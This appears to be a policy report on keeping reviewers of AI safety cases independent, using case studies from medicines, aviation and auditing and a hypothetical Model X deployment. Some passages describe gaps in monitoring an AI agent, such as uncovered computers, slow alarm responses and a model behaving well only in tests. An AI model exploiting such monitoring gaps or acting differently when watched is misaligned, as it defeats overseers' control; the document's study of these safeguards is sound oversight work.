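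Sequential reviewers can face a milder version of this problem. If a reviewer rejects a submission for three reasons and the developer fixes all three, raising a fourth looks unfair and makes the reviewer look careless for having missed it the first time.

Reviewers can also lose independence more subtly, by adopting the developer's framing. The Model X safety case focuses on how quickly staff answer alarms. A reviewer who has spent three months discussing whether the true figure is 50 or 70 minutes may never ask what an agent could do in an hour. If the agent could copy the company's code in five minutes, either response time would be far too slow.

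### Access, jobs and selected evidence

Reviewers who work by agreement with a developer need its goodwill. METR lists 22 risk assessments and evaluations, 19 of them done in partnership with companies. The other three concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped cooperating, METR would lose access to most of the unreleased models and internal records that it wants to study.

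Concern about future access can affect what reviewers write. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says it was aware that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This concern influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its findings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI. Some of these edits may have improved the report, but readers cannot tell which.

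Needing the developer's goodwill also weakens a reviewer's position before the work starts. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release but got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortage of time, and it could have done little else short of refusing the job.

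The prospect of a future job creates a similar pressure. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Specialists who come from AI companies may own shares that they cannot sell for some time. Personal ties are also common. NPR reports that METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people under review. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave few competent reviewers.

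A reviewer with no money or job at stake can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer chooses all the evidence. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate in the Hugging Face incident (26 June to 13 July). In its first review of Anthropic, METR (2025) judged the evidence "reasonably complete", meaning it saw few areas where a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion. This check is useful only for gaps that the reviewer can recognise.

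Employees can reveal other gaps if they feel free to speak. CNBC (2026) reported that two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will depend even more on what the company decides to give them.

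These problems do not affect the two methods of review equally:

| Problem | Collaborative review | Sequential review |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a text one helped to write | Serious, because the reviewer's suggestions become part of the case | Mild, and mostly after several rounds |
| Adopting the developer's framing | Serious, because the reviewer spends months with the drafts | Smaller, because the reviewer can analyse the risks first |
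| Needing goodwill for access | Serious without legal powers, because the reviewer needs access again and again | Smaller, because the reviewer needs less access, but still present |
| Money and future jobs | About the same | About the same |
| Seeing only selected evidence | Smaller, if the reviewer can choose what to see and whom to question | Serious, because the developer has assembled the whole submission |

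### Aducanumab: writing a document with the company

Biogen developed aducanumab, which it sold as Aduhelm, to slow Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When the company analysed more of the data, a high dose appeared to slow patients' decline by 22% in one trial but showed no benefit in the other. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, then worked with Biogen to interpret the conflicting results.

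Staff of two US House committees investigated what followed. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the 12 months from July 2019, or more than two a week. The full number is unknown because the FDA did not properly record every contact, although its own procedures required it to.

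The FDA and Biogen also spent months preparing a joint briefing document for the agency's advisory committee of outside experts. Usually, the company and the FDA each write their own. The House investigators concluded that the joint document did not adequately represent disagreement within the FDA, whose statistical reviewer thought the evidence too weak. His review was attached, but the main text was much more favourable to the drug.

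On 6 November 2020, the FDA's advisory committee considered whether the one positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no, nobody voted yes and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June anyway, through a faster route called accelerated approval. Its grounds were that aducanumab reduced amyloid plaques in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned.

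The FDA defended its decision as a scientific evaluation of the data. It said its job includes frequent contact with companies so that it has the information it needs, and that an internal review had found its pre-application contacts with Biogen appropriate. This is a reasonable defence of the number of meetings, since two contradictory trials raise many questions and 115 contacts might be a sensible way to answer them. But it doesn't do much to excuse the missing records, because nobody can now check what the two sides discussed in those conversations.

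The joint document is the best evidence that helping to write a text affects judgement. The FDA officials who worked on it favoured the drug, while the outside experts, who did not help write it, rejected its main argument almost unanimously. The FDA's own statistical reviewer also rejected that argument, even though he had the same data as the officials.

But the officials may have favoured the drug before they started working with Biogen, which would explain both the frequent meetings and the approval. The disease was also fatal, no approved drug slowed the decline, and patient groups were pressing for one that did. The case shows that joint writing can hide disagreement from readers, but it is much less certain whether the FDA would have refused the drug if its reviewers had kept more distance from Biogen.

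### The Boeing 737 MAX: company employees who act for the regulator

Boeing's own employees carried out many of the regulator's checks. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer. Boeing selected employees, known as authorised representatives, to review designs and test results and approve some of them on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervised the arrangement, but Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers.

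Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not fully understand the change.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a response within four seconds. Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

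Boeing's authorised representatives had the regulator's authority but were not organisationally independent of the company. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee also obtained, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure in their work, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure whether pressure changed any particular decision, but it is unusually direct evidence from people in this position.

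Delegation also left the FAA with too little knowledge of its own. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about what MCAS did and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The House committee also described FAA managers overruling their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

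The FAA defended delegation mostly on practical grounds. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegation had also existed for decades, during which American airline travel had become much safer. Both points are relevant to AI, where regulators will struggle to hire enough experts. But the FAA could have delegated routine checks and still done its own review of a new system that could push an aircraft's nose down.

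Concealment explains part of the failure. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A regulator that read only finished submissions could have received the same false information. More contact with Boeing's test engineers might even have helped if the FAA's own staff had asked the questions.

The Boeing case is strong evidence against letting a developer's employees act as its regulator. It is weaker evidence against embedded evaluators such as Apollo's staff at OpenAI, because the developer does not decide their promotions. The Boeing employees are more like the senior OpenAI managers who can veto a training run.

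### The Nimrod: an independent adviser who had not read the reports

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the Nimrod's safety case the year before.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the official inquiry, describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole safety case to the manufacturer, BAE. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in it, and very few knew it existed. BAE presented the case as complete in a slide presentation, and the other participants signed it off, although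 about 40% of the risks remained open or lacked proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

The ministry had paid another company, QinetiQ, to act as an independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, found that QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent an inadequately briefed representative to the crucial meeting. QinetiQ endorsed BAE's work without reading its reports or checking whether it had dealt with the risks properly. The inquiry also found that BAE had concealed from its customer how much work remained unfinished.

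QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE. It was a separate company, worked for the ministry and had not written the safety case. It failed because it did not do the work, and another promise of independence from BAE would not have changed that. The ministry also wanted the project finished, and an adviser can please such a client by agreeing, even if the client is not the company under review.

The Nimrod case is therefore mostly a warning about sequential review. The manufacturer submitted a finished document, the reviewer approved it, and nobody compared it carefully with the aircraft. Closer contact with the RAF's engineers would probably have helped, since they knew how the aircraft leaked and how crews used it. The inquiry found that routine audits of military safety cases were similarly weak, because auditors tended to check the process rather than the argument. Haddon-Cave cites similar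 evidence from the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors followed "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

An AI auditor could make the same mistake. The auditor of Model X might confirm that the developer has a monitoring policy, that a manager has signed it and that staff have completed their training, and still not find out that the monitor misses one research team's computers.

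### What researchers have measured

Inquiries examine disasters and scandals, so they provide little evidence of how often reviewers' closeness to a company affects ordinary reviews. Researchers have measured this in other fields by comparing how reviewers behave when their incentives or histories with the company differ.

The best evidence on payment comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year field experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid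 these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the fee. A pollution reading also has a right answer that another engineer can check the same week, while reviewers of AI safety cases often have no comparable way to check their conclusions.

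*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) examines the effect of familiarity using seven years of restaurant inspections in Florida. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making a second visit. Familiar inspectors may be more lenient, or may look in the same places each time. A restaurant may also learn what a particular inspector notices and fix only that, as a developer might after several rounds of a reviewer's comments. The comparison is less reliable than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the inspectors at random for the study.

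In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the same state-chartered banks on a fixed timetable, which allows a cleaner comparison between them. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. The state supervisors seemed more concerned about the local economy and had fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

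Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a job in industry makes reviewers more lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found mostly the opposite among 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined law firms defending companies against the commission had generally pursued tougher cases, possibly to demonstrate their skill.

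AI evaluators probably resemble the patent examiners more closely, because the company they review may later hire them. Even so, an AI company might prefer to hire an evaluator who found a fault its own staff had missed. None of these studies followed inspectors stationed permanently inside one company, who would be the closest parallel to embedded evaluators.

### How AI evaluators are funded

METR relies mainly on donations and lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts model access and large amounts of free computing from the companies. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this support "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

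The computing is probably the smaller problem. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. CNBC reports that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The credits for that investigation would have cost it about 0.6% of the new money:

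$400,000 ÷ $71 million ≈ 0.6%

METR also uses free credits in its other work, so the total is higher, but it has enough money to buy many of them. It could not have bought the 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents did, because OpenAI does not sell them. Refusing payment makes METR financially independent, but it still depends just as much on each company's permission to see material like this.

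Refusing payment from AI companies is also expensive for reviewers. METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that judging increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work at those companies. METR therefore has to compete with the companies for staff while declining their money.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate, as auditors in established industries do. To protect its judgement, it refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

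Although these rules stop a developer from paying for a particular answer, an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors have to consider whether an unfavourable report will leave them without business. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Anthropic's embedded evaluators from Accenture raise a similar question, since Anthropic pays for their work and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

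One advantage of charging fees is that an evaluator can hire more people when more companies want reviews, without first persuading a foundation to fund it. Fees also threaten independence less if the evaluator has many clients, because it can afford to lose one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI evaluator may not be able to afford that.

Evaluators funded by donations can depend on a few donors instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, relies mainly on donors, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A foundation has no model awaiting approval, so it has less reason than a developer to want a favourable report. But many donors to AI safety give because they believe AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator may feel some pressure to find danger. A developer that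 suspects this can check the evaluator's tests against its own records, but the public usually has no records to check if it suspects an evaluator of favouring a developer.

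## Proposed safeguards for independent review

A regulator can reduce these pressures by deciding who does each part of a review, what they write down, who pays them and what they may publish. Medicines, nuclear and bank regulators already use some of the safeguards described here. AI researchers and evaluators have proposed others, which have had little use in practice so far.

### Separate people for advice and judgement

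A reviewer who suggested a test may be reluctant to criticise it later. One remedy is to have different people advise the developer and judge the result. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has had to work out how to separate these roles when experts are scarce.

Before a company applies to sell a medicine in the EU, it can ask EMA how to design its clinical trials. Companies do this for about two-thirds of the medicines they later apply to sell. Two experts, called coordinators, lead the work on each request. Once the company applies, two experts called rapporteurs each assess the data and draft a report for the committee that votes on the medicine. EMA used to let a coordinator become a rapporteur for the same medicine.

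In 2017 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office oversees the conduct of EU bodies, opened an inquiry into how the European Medicines Agency deals with drug developers before they apply for marketing authorisation. Coordinators lead the agency's scientific advice to developers, and two rapporteurs later lead the evaluation of each application. According to her *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019), one of the two rapporteurs had also been a coordinator for the same medicine in about 10% of the evaluations in 2017 and 2018. In one case each year, both rapporteurs had been coordinators.

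O'Reilly did not identify any medicine that EMA had wrongly approved because of this overlap. She argued that people are naturally reluctant to contradict their own advice, and that the rapporteurs' drafts could strongly influence what the committee discussed. However, the committee does sometimes disagree with its rapporteurs.

When the inquiry opened, EMA's executive director, Guido Rasi, defended the agency in a letter (European Medicines Agency, 2017). He said that EU law requires EMA to give advice, and that good advice keeps patients out of useless trials. He added that no single person decides on a medicine, because about 30 committee members discuss each one. EMA later told the Ombudsman that some fields have so few experts that barring any of them from either role could harm public health.

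EMA also reported that 15% of companies that followed its advice failed to win approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. Good advice could explain the difference, but so could assessors being lenient about trials they helped to design. Careful companies may also be more likely both to take advice and to develop good medicines.

O'Reilly suggested that EMA separate advising companies from evaluating their drugs as far as possible. At a minimum, one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent role in the earlier advice. If EMA saw no alternative to appointing someone who had coordinated that advice, it should publish its reasons. In *EMA takes note of the European Ombudsman’s decision on pre-submission activities*, the agency promised to study these suggestions. The Pink Sheet's *Major Inquiry Into EMA Pre-Submission Meetings And Bias Risk Concludes* reports that EMA later changed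 its procedures so that experts who advise a company do not evaluate the same drug.

An AI regulator could copy this rule, and might need it more than EMA did. EMA's coordinators advise on how to run a trial, whereas someone who comments on drafts of a safety case also helps shape its argument. But giving the adviser and the reviewer separate job titles may achieve little if they share an office and a manager who wants the project to succeed.

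### A log of contacts and saved drafts

Because the FDA kept incomplete records of its contacts with Biogen, investigators could not check what the two had discussed. O'Reilly suggested that when EMA publishes its final assessment of a medicine, it also publish a detailed log of its pre-application contacts with the company, including the experts' names.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said it could not name the staff who attended these meetings because it had to protect them from outside pressure. Companies and national authorities worried that publishing the advice would reveal trade secrets and discourage companies from asking for it. A regulator could meet most of these objections to publication by keeping a full log of the meetings and releasing parts of it after the decision.

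AI regulators should save the drafts of safety cases too. Suppose the March draft of the Model X safety case says that the monitor reads every agent session, and the May draft says that it reads every session "on the main cluster". Anyone who compares the two can ask whether the developer extended the monitor or only narrowed the claim. METR publishes a review of each report as first received, which serves a similar purpose.

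Saving drafts is easy, but people may change their behaviour if they know others will read them. A nervous developer may have its lawyers polish the first draft, and an official may give frank advice by phone instead of in writing. The regulator can require its staff to write a note of every call, but it will struggle to catch those who don't.

### A risk analysis before reading the developer's

A reviewer who starts with the developer's account of the danger may never think of a different one. Reviewers can instead do their own analysis and compare it with the developer's, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case had already read the developer's argument when they did their own analysis.

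A regulator could better protect reviewers from the developer's framing by having them list what could go wrong before they read the safety case. The developer would first send only a description of the model, its tools and its permissions. The regulator would store a dated copy of the reviewers' list before giving them the safety case. The reviewers would then ask the developer about any danger on their list that it had not addressed.

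The main weakness of this safeguard is that the developer also supplies the description. If the description leaves out the research team's computers, the reviewers probably won't think of an agent escaping through them. Reviewers who have read many safety cases from other companies may also copy those companies' assumptions without noticing.

### A second team that has seen no drafts

A second team can judge the final text without having to defend earlier advice. It could also write the risk case. But the team must learn the system from the beginning, and the developer's staff will have to answer some questions twice.

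Having several evaluation teams is useful only if readers can see where the teams disagree. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, called on AI companies to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise. Companies should encourage evaluators to explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the companies' employees. A rule like this would have made it harder for the FDA and Biogen to leave a statistician's objections out of the main text of their joint document.

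Two review teams may still think alike. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the Forum's 12 member organisations have overlapping personnel (a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce) and that many grew with money from the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Bak-Coleman sees these ties as a serious threat to independence from the AI industry. A regulator that hired METR to check Transluce, or the reverse, might get two reviews based on the same assumptions about which risks matter, though the ties don't show that either organisation would go easy on a developer.

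### Rotation and cooling-off periods

The Florida study found that inspectors who return to the same restaurant report fewer violations than inspectors who are new to it. Some regulators move their staff for similar reasons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, which Bak-Coleman considers the model for embedded evaluators. The commission has long limited these inspectors to seven years at one site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, normally replaces the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years.

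US bank examiners also face a cooling-off period. Section 10(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act applies to senior examiners who had continuing, broad responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last 12 months in the job. They cannot take paid work from that bank for a year after they leave.

If an AI developer released a model every two months, an inspector who stayed for seven years would see 42 of them. A shorter limit, perhaps two years, seems more sensible, but each departing inspector takes away knowledge of the company, such as which team keeps poor logs. Replacing half of the inspectors at a time would preserve some of that knowledge.

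Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods both for auditors who move to AI companies and for people who leave AI companies to become auditors. They also propose standard terms for audits, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Long waiting periods would make reviewers harder to find in a field with so few specialists. They would exclude people who recently left a frontier developer and know its methods best, and some experts would refuse a reviewing job that barred them from the industry afterwards.

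The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant financial tie join a panel's discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A similar compromise could let a former employee of Model X's developer explain to the reviewers how the monitor works but take no part in judging it.

### Pay that does not depend on the findings

The Forum's letter says that evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on what they find. This rule is sensible, but few companies would offer a contract that broke it. Evaluators are more likely to worry about losing the next job after a harsh report, so the letter also calls for funding they can trust to continue after they publish unflattering findings.

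Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. A single developer could then no longer punish a critical assessor by cutting off its income, but the companies could still agree to shrink the fund after a year of bad reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which suggests that it regards them as optional.

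A compulsory levy would be safer because the companies could not withdraw from it. ONR already recovers its costs from nuclear operators this way. The regulator could also assign reviewers itself, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, although random assignment works badly when only a few people understand a particular kind of test. Both changes would probably need new law.

No payment scheme ends an evaluator's dependence on the company for access. Only a legal right to return would do that.

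### Protected conversations with staff

Reviewers can miss a fault if the company chooses which staff they interview or sits in on the interviews. The Forum's letter calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". It also calls for evaluators to be able to speak promptly to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say, which would let them take a warning to the board if managers ignore it.

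The letter protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, but not the employees who talk to them. This is a serious omission after the dismissals at OpenAI, because an employee has more to lose from one conversation than an evaluator does. A regulator would need a broader rule than California's SB 53, one that covers ordinary answers to a reviewer's questions, including answers that turn out to be wrong.

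Reviewers can also make it harder for managers to work out who said what. For Model X, they could interview all 20 people on the weekend rota for an hour each, so that nobody stands out. If one mentions that the monitor was off on a particular Sunday, the reviewers could request the records for six weekends instead of one. These steps take more time, and they offer little protection if only two people knew about the fault.

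### Publication, redactions and the developer's reply

If a company can veto an evaluator's report, it can hide the worst findings. Under the Forum's letter, evaluators would have full editorial control, and companies could ask only for redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The redaction process would have a time limit, but the letter does not specify how long it would be or who would settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues add that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators should receive the full text even when the public gets a shortened version.

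Readers also need to know what has been removed from a report. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo explain how removed evidence affects its conclusions, and a regulator could make such a statement standard. In the Model X report, the statement might read: "We removed two paragraphs about the alarm system for security reasons. Our finding on response times depends on them." Almost any detail about training could count as intellectual property, so someone with the full text should check whether the reason given for a removal is genuine.

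Reviewers make mistakes, so the developer should have a chance to correct them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Corrections are hard to tell apart from undue influence when the final text doesn't show what changed, as happened when METR revised parts of its Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI.

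A separate, published reply would keep the developer's objections to the reviewer's judgments apart from its factual corrections. Suppose the developer of Model X points out that its alarm log uses a different time zone, so an alarm listed under Sunday went off on Monday morning. The reviewer should correct this and list the change. If the developer also wants "slow" replaced with "within the expected range", it can argue for that in its reply. The exchange might take a week, and some reviewers will soften their language in advance to avoid a public argument.

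### The Forum's letter, AEF-1 and Apollo's principles

Evaluators have written three sets of conditions that cover many of these safeguards. Transluce's *Governance* describes the first, AEF-1, as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations and dates it to 4 December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 and the second set, the letter of 18 September 2026. The third, Apollo's principles, followed on 30 September.

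All three set minimum conditions and call for evaluators to report publicly on at least part of their work, but their purposes differ. The letter sets out what AI companies should grant. AEF-1 lists conditions for evaluators to check and disclose. Apollo Research proposes a design for the assessment, in which a developer makes a specific safety claim and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. Apollo limits its principles to the risk that models covertly subvert their developers.

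Apollo's design suits a safety case because each claim about Model X could be assessed. But an evaluator who tests only the developer's claims could miss a danger that the developer never mentioned. A separate risk analysis would help identify such dangers.

The letter has the strictest rules on business ties, under which frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so it would probably not qualify to evaluate Anthropic. The letter also calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior staff have for comparable risk assessments, and OpenAI's agreements fall short of that standard.

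AEF-1 has attracted the most detailed criticism. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor while evaluating the developer. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

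Bak-Coleman describes a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the job talks even though this question did not require it. The example is therefore better evidence of a gap in the checklist than of secrecy at METR.

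He also argues that AEF-1 does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work to continue. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The letter's ban on ownership or governance by frontier AI companies would prohibit control by a competitor, but perhaps not a small investment.

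The letter does not require a company to wait for evaluators' findings before training or releasing a model. It also does not stop evaluators from assessing a safety case they helped write. Its ban on other significant business might cover a paid consultant, but not someone who comments on drafts for free.

Enforcement is the largest gap. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without a uniform set of rules, and the letter's signatories want conditions like theirs to be binding and enforced. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The risk of losing accreditation would give evaluators a reason to follow the rules, but the body would need other powers to make a developer open its logs.

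### Model X under a combined procedure

A regulator could combine most of these safeguards in one review. For the internal deployment of Model X, it might work like this:

1. In February, the developer sends a description of the model, its tools and its permissions. A drafting team and a judging team each write their own list of dangers, and the regulator stores dated copies.
2. From March to May, the drafting team comments on the safety case. It can question evidence and suggest tests, but cannot promise that a claim will pass. The regulator logs every contact and saves every draft.
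3. On 1 June, the developer submits a final text that names the exact version of Model X. The drafting team stops work.
4. The judging team, which has seen no drafts, reads the submission, chooses staff to interview and runs its own tests. It writes a provisional judgement before it opens the log and the drafts.
5. The developer has five working days to correct facts and write a reply.
6. An official from neither team decides whether employees may use the model. The regulator publishes the decision, the reasons, any disagreement between reviewers, the developer's reply and a statement of what it removed.

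Suppose the drafting team suggests weekend alarm drills. The developer runs four, and staff answer within an hour each time. The judging team notices that all four took place at ten on a Saturday morning, so it holds an unannounced drill at three on a Sunday morning. Nobody responds for more than two hours. The judging team can report this easily because it did not suggest the original drills.

The February list also includes an agent that copies the company's code in five minutes, so the judging team asks what happens between the alarm and the response. The official allows use only on weekdays, and only after the developer has set the system to pause an agent automatically when an alarm goes off.

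The drafts also show that in May the developer narrowed its claim about the monitor to sessions "on the main cluster" to satisfy a comment from the drafting team. The research group's computers remain uncovered. The judging team might have found this gap from the final text alone, but the change of wording makes it obvious.

The procedure would catch some failures much more reliably than others:

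| Failure | Would the procedure catch it? |
|---|---|
| The reviewer defends a test that it suggested | Probably, because the judging team has no stake in the test |
| The reviewer adopts the developer's view of the danger | Often, if the early list of dangers is good |
| The developer changes the wording and leaves the system as it was | Probably, because the judging team can compare drafts and check the system |
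| Officials hide disagreement between reviewers | Usually, if the law requires them to publish it |
| The developer leaves a system out of its description | Sometimes, through interviews and the reviewers' own tests |
| The developer falsifies records | Sometimes, if employees feel safe enough to talk |
| Both teams share a mistaken assumption | Rarely |
| Model X behaves well only in tests | Rarely, because both teams have the same imperfect methods |
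| The developer changes the model after approval | No, unless the change triggers a new review |

The official could also ignore the judging team. The FDA approved aducanumab after its advisers had rejected the main argument for it. Publishing the judgement would let outsiders see that the official had overruled it and ask why, but would not prevent a bad decision.

### Too few reviewers for two teams

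Two teams don't require twice as many people. Suppose the judging team needs four person-months for each model, as the DeepMind review did, and the drafting team needs two. Twelve models a year would then require six full-time reviewers:

12 models × (4 + 2) person-months = 72 person-months a year

72 ÷ 12 months = 6 reviewers

This assumes that the work arrives evenly and no reviewer falls ill. At any time, four reviewers would be judging one model while two commented on drafts for later ones. Those two could not judge the models they had advised on, so the same four people would always do the judging. If the only monitoring expert were an adviser, no judging team would include one. A few extra reviewers would let people advise on one company's model and judge another's.

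When a regulator cannot find those people, it could use the Ombudsman's fallback and ensure that at least one of two lead reviewers is new to the case. It would publish the reasons for any overlap. An expert who had commented on drafts could still answer the judging team's questions without voting, as on the American heart panels. These compromises reduce independence somewhat, because a new reviewer who doesn't understand the monitor will depend heavily on the colleague who does.

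The regulator could also borrow reviewers from a public institute in another country. This would help if only one country were short of reviewers, but much less if every country wanted the same few dozen specialists. The borrowed reviewers would also need permission to see trade secrets and security details, and getting it could take longer than the review.

If a regulator has only enough people for one team, it should probably give up detailed comments on drafts and keep the independent judgement. It can still explain its criteria early and tell the developer to record when staff answer alarms, which takes much less time than reading five drafts. The developer would lose useful advice, and some faults would surface only in June, when they cost more to fix. But if all the regulator's staff worked on the drafts, everyone available to judge the Model X safety case would have helped to write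 it.
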